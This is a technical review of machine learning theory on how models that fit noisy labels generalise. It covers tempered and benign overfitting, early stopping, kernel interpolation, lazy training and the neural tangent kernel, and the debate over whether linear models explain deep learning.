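Mallinar and colleagues tested these predictions on random inputs from a sphere, with labels that were pure Gaussian noise of variance 1, so the best predictor was zero everywhere. As n grew, the error fell towards zero for a Gaussian kernel with a ridge penalty of 0.1, levelled off for a Laplace kernel with no penalty, and eventually grew for a Gaussian kernel with no penalty. The Laplace kernel's final error was roughly proportional to 1/q, as predicted.

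In high dimensions, the Gaussian kernel's error took more examples to diverge. On a 1,000-dimensional sphere, it had not begun to diverge even with a million. The kernel's overfitting also looked tempered on MNIST, which has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels each. The classification describes what happens as the number of examples grows to infinity, and a real dataset can be far too small to show that behaviour.

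### Neural networks trained on wrong labels

In the same work, Mallinar and colleagues then measured how the test error of neural networks depends on label noise. The main experiments used a Wide ResNet, a large convolutional network, on three tasks: CIFAR-10 with its ten classes, CIFAR-10 reduced to animals against vehicles, and photographs of house numbers showing 0 or 1. They replaced up to 90% of the labels in the ten-class task and up to 50% in the others. They then trained the networks on samples of increasing size until the networks fitted the training data, and tested them on correctly labelled images.

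Test error rose with the fraction of wrong labels, and more data did not remove the increase. In all the classification experiments, the curves seemed to approach a straight line with a slope of about one, so that each additional percentage point of wrong labels added about one percentage point to the test error. Copying the label of the nearest training example gives the same slope when the classes are cleanly separated, because the copied label is wrong as often as the training labels are. By this measure, the networks did not average out the noise. The earlier linear classifier with one strong feature and ten million weak ones was much less sensitive to wrong labels, since flipping 10% of them added only about one percentage point to its error.

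A simpler task gave the same result. The correct label was 1 for every input, and the experimenters flipped some labels to −1. A three-layer network trained until it fitted these labels did not learn to predict 1 for every input, even with very large training sets.

Stopping training earlier helped. When Mallinar and colleagues chose the stopping time by cross-validation, the error on the house numbers approached zero as n grew, even with many wrong labels. In a regression task with noisy labels around a constant, the test error was close to its optimum early in training and began to rise when the training error fell below the noise variance, the point at which a network must start to fit noise.

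This is good evidence that exact fitting was not benign for these networks. But the datasets were of moderate size, and Mallinar and colleagues leave open whether other tasks or architectures behave differently.

### Does late training always do harm?

In newer experiments, some networks have performed almost as well with continued training as with early stopping. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, trained networks on 5,600 correctly labelled CIFAR-10 images of cats and dogs and 1,400 images of cars with random labels, then tested them on new images of cats and dogs.

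Shallow networks, and models with only the last layer trained on fixed random features, got worse late in training as they fitted the random labels. Larger and deeper networks hardly got worse. With about 100 parameters per example, their best test results came after they had reproduced the random label of every car. The pattern persisted when Boncoraglio and Zdeborová changed the loss function and the optimiser, gave random labels to some of the cats and dogs instead, and varied the fraction of random labels up to 80%.

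An older experiment supports the same conclusion. *Reconsidering Overfitting in the Age of Overparameterized Models* (Frei, Muthukumar and Yang, 2023), a conference tutorial, presents results from 2020 on CIFAR-10 with 15% label noise. Training large networks to the end was no worse than stopping at the best time.

These findings are compatible with tempered overfitting, because a network that gains nothing from stopping early may still predict worse than it would with clean labels. The final error also varied substantially with the amount of noise and data. The networks assigned every training image to its given class, but they did not fit the labels exactly, since their squared training loss stayed above zero. However, the findings conflict with the clear benefit of early stopping on the house numbers. Sample size may be part of the reason, because Boncoraglio and Zdeborová used at most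 9,216 images, and the benefit in the earlier work became clearer as n grew.

Boncoraglio and Zdeborová also prove that interpolation can be the best point in training, for kernels of the form h(xᵀx′/q) with q proportional to n. A random direction determines the correct class, and a fraction p of the labels are random. As in Liang and Rakhlin's analysis, the curvature of h acts as a hidden ridge penalty. Relative to the slope of h at zero, this penalty is

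b = [h(1) − h(0) − h′(0)]/h′(0).

The test error falls all the way to interpolation if b is at least

π/(2(1 − p)²) − 1,

which is the label variance that a linear function cannot explain divided by the variance that it can. If b is smaller, stopping early is better.

With 20% random labels, the threshold for b is 1.45. The kernel exp(xᵀx′/q) has b = 0.72, so it benefits from early stopping. The kernel exp(2xᵀx′/q) has b = 2.19 and improves until it fits every label. The interpolator of a kernel exactly at the threshold has a lower error than any other kernel of this form at any stage of training. Its hidden penalty equals the best ridge penalty, so early stopping cannot improve it. The theorem applies to fixed kernels, and how deep networks come to behave similarly remains unexplained.

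Proofs for neural networks cover only limited cases. In their review of earlier work, Karhadkar and colleagues describe a 2023 result for two-layer networks trained on a constant target with flipped labels. Overfitting is tempered when the input has one coordinate and benign when the number of coordinates is at least of order n² ln n. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, that would be on the order of 27 billion coordinates, but each image has only 3,072.

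### When a network behaves like a linear model

A neural network is not linear in its parameters, but it is nearly so over short distances. If training starts at θ₀ and ends nearby at θ, the output is approximately

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + (θ − θ₀)ᵀ∇f(x; θ₀).

The gradient ∇f(x; θ₀) is a vector of fixed features, one for each parameter. Gradient descent on this linear model finds the exact fit closest to θ₀, so the parameter change θ − θ₀ is a minimum-norm interpolator. The kernel of these features is the neural tangent kernel, and researchers call training in this regime lazy.

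The approximation holds when the parameters need to move only a little. For example, suppose a model with one parameter θ has output s(θ² − 1), starts at θ = 1, and must fit the label 1. With s = 1, θ must rise to 1.414, and the model's feature, the derivative 2sθ, grows by 41%. With s = 100, θ needs to rise only to 1.005, and the feature grows by 0.5%. A large output scale therefore keeps the features almost fixed. Greater width has a similar effect, because when there are many parameters, each needs to change only slightly.

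Montanari considers a two-layer network with N hidden units, q Gaussian inputs and an initial output of zero. Training changes only the first layer, which has d = Nq parameters. If s is the output scale, lazy training reaches an exact fit when s√d is at least a constant times n. The trained network also stays close to its linear approximation if s or N is large enough. At the usual scale, s = 1, the condition requires d to be well above n². Montanari suspects that d well above n would be enough.

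The gap between these two conditions matters in practice. The network that fitted random labels in the experiments of Zhang and colleagues had 33 times as many parameters as training images, but the condition d well above n² would require more than 2.5 billion. (It was also a deep convolutional network, which the theorem does not cover.)

Much of the linear theory carries over to the lazy regime. Once d is well above n, adding hidden units hardly changes the test error, which is already close to that of an infinitely wide network. For ReLU networks, whose hidden units set negative values to zero, the tangent kernel has the same eigenvalue decay as the Laplace kernel when the inputs lie on a sphere. Mallinar and colleagues therefore expect tempered overfitting from very wide ReLU networks.

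### What fixed features cannot learn

Networks in the lazy regime also have the limits of fixed features, such as learning only low-degree polynomials in high dimensions. Montanari presents a 2019 theorem that gives the degree for inputs spread evenly over a sphere and kernels that depend only on xᵀx′. If n is well above q^m but well below q^(m+1) for a whole number m, the fit learns only the part of the target that is a polynomial of degree at most m. No kernel of this kind does better, with or without a penalty, so exact interpolation is optimal in that sense.

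In Montanari's main counterexample, the target is a single hidden unit, g(w*ᵀx), where w* is an unknown unit vector. Suppose that g is smooth and increasing. A network with one hidden unit can learn this target by gradient descent from somewhat more than q examples, with excess risk at most of order q ln n/n. A very wide network can represent the same solution, but lazy training does not find it. When n is between q and q², the lazily trained network learns only the linear part of g.

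How much of the target the lazy network misses depends on g. If g is close to the function that sets negative inputs to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, the linear part accounts for about 73% of the target's variance, so the network misses the other 27%. With q = 100, it would need well over 10,000 examples to also learn the quadratic part.

The small network succeeds because training on the labels turns its one feature towards w*, the direction that matters. In Bayesian terms, the lazy network's prior does not depend on the labels and spreads its variance over all directions. When features are fixed and favour no direction, no choice of penalty can replace learning the direction from the labels.

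### Do the linear results explain deep learning?

Wilson argues that soft preferences explain both neural networks and linear models, and has stronger evidence for this than the polynomial example. A Gaussian process, which has fixed features, fitted CIFAR-10 with altered labels exactly and still predicted reasonably well. Its accuracy declined steadily as more labels were altered, the same behaviour that had puzzled Zhang and colleagues in neural networks. Wilson also cites a compression-based bound that guarantees, with 95% confidence, a test error of at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10 for a network with millions of parameters.

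Wilson accepts that networks differ from linear models in some respects, and lists representation learning, the learning of features from data, among the differences. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, similarly notes that theorems about lazy training may explain why wide networks reach a good fit without explaining feature learning. The disagreement is therefore about how much of deep learning's success can be explained by what networks and linear models have in common.

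Researchers disagree about whether good generalisation depends on the particular biases of gradient descent. Wilson argues that it does not, because parameter settings that fit the data and predict well vastly outnumber those that fit and predict badly. The evidence includes a 2022 experiment in which researchers drew random parameters until a network fitted its training data, and found that it predicted about as well as trained networks. Later experimenters disputed this comparison and found that gradient descent did better, especially in wide networks.

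Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) proved in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* that whether a network needs gradient descent to generalise can depend on its shape. They studied recovering a low-rank matrix from a few linear measurements, using a product of several weight matrices as the model. As the width grows, random weights that fit the measurements become no better at generalising than weights drawn without using the data, although gradient descent is known to generalise well in such problems. As the depth grows, random weights that fit the measurements come to generalise perfectly, at least for a linear model with normalised Gaussian weights.

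In the linear case, width hurts because the product of very wide random matrices has nearly independent Gaussian entries. This amounts to the isotropic parameter-norm prior, under which the measurements give no information about the directions they miss. The theorem is a counterexample to the general claim that gradient descent is unnecessary, but it doesn't count against the importance of soft preferences, because gradient descent's bias towards low rank is itself a soft preference.

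The main evidence that feature learning needs a separate theory comes from Montanari's single-unit target, where fixed features fail and learned features succeed on the same data. The cat and dog experiments only partly support this view. Models with fixed random features deteriorated late in training, but so did two-layer networks that learned their features, so depth and size must matter as well.

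Wilson is right that neural networks are not the only models that can fit noise and still predict well, since linear models can too. But linear models explain much less about why a trained network predicts well on a particular task, because that depends on features that the linear theory takes as given.

### Do the largest models interpolate?

Much of this debate concerns networks that can fit their training data exactly, and the largest current models may not do so. Wilson remarks in passing that large language models are "in many cases not overparametrized". A model with fewer parameters than training examples generally cannot match arbitrary labels, so the theory of interpolation would not apply to it directly. Wilson's remark concerns parameter counts rather than measured training error, so it gives a reason to doubt that such models interpolate but does not establish that none of them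 do.
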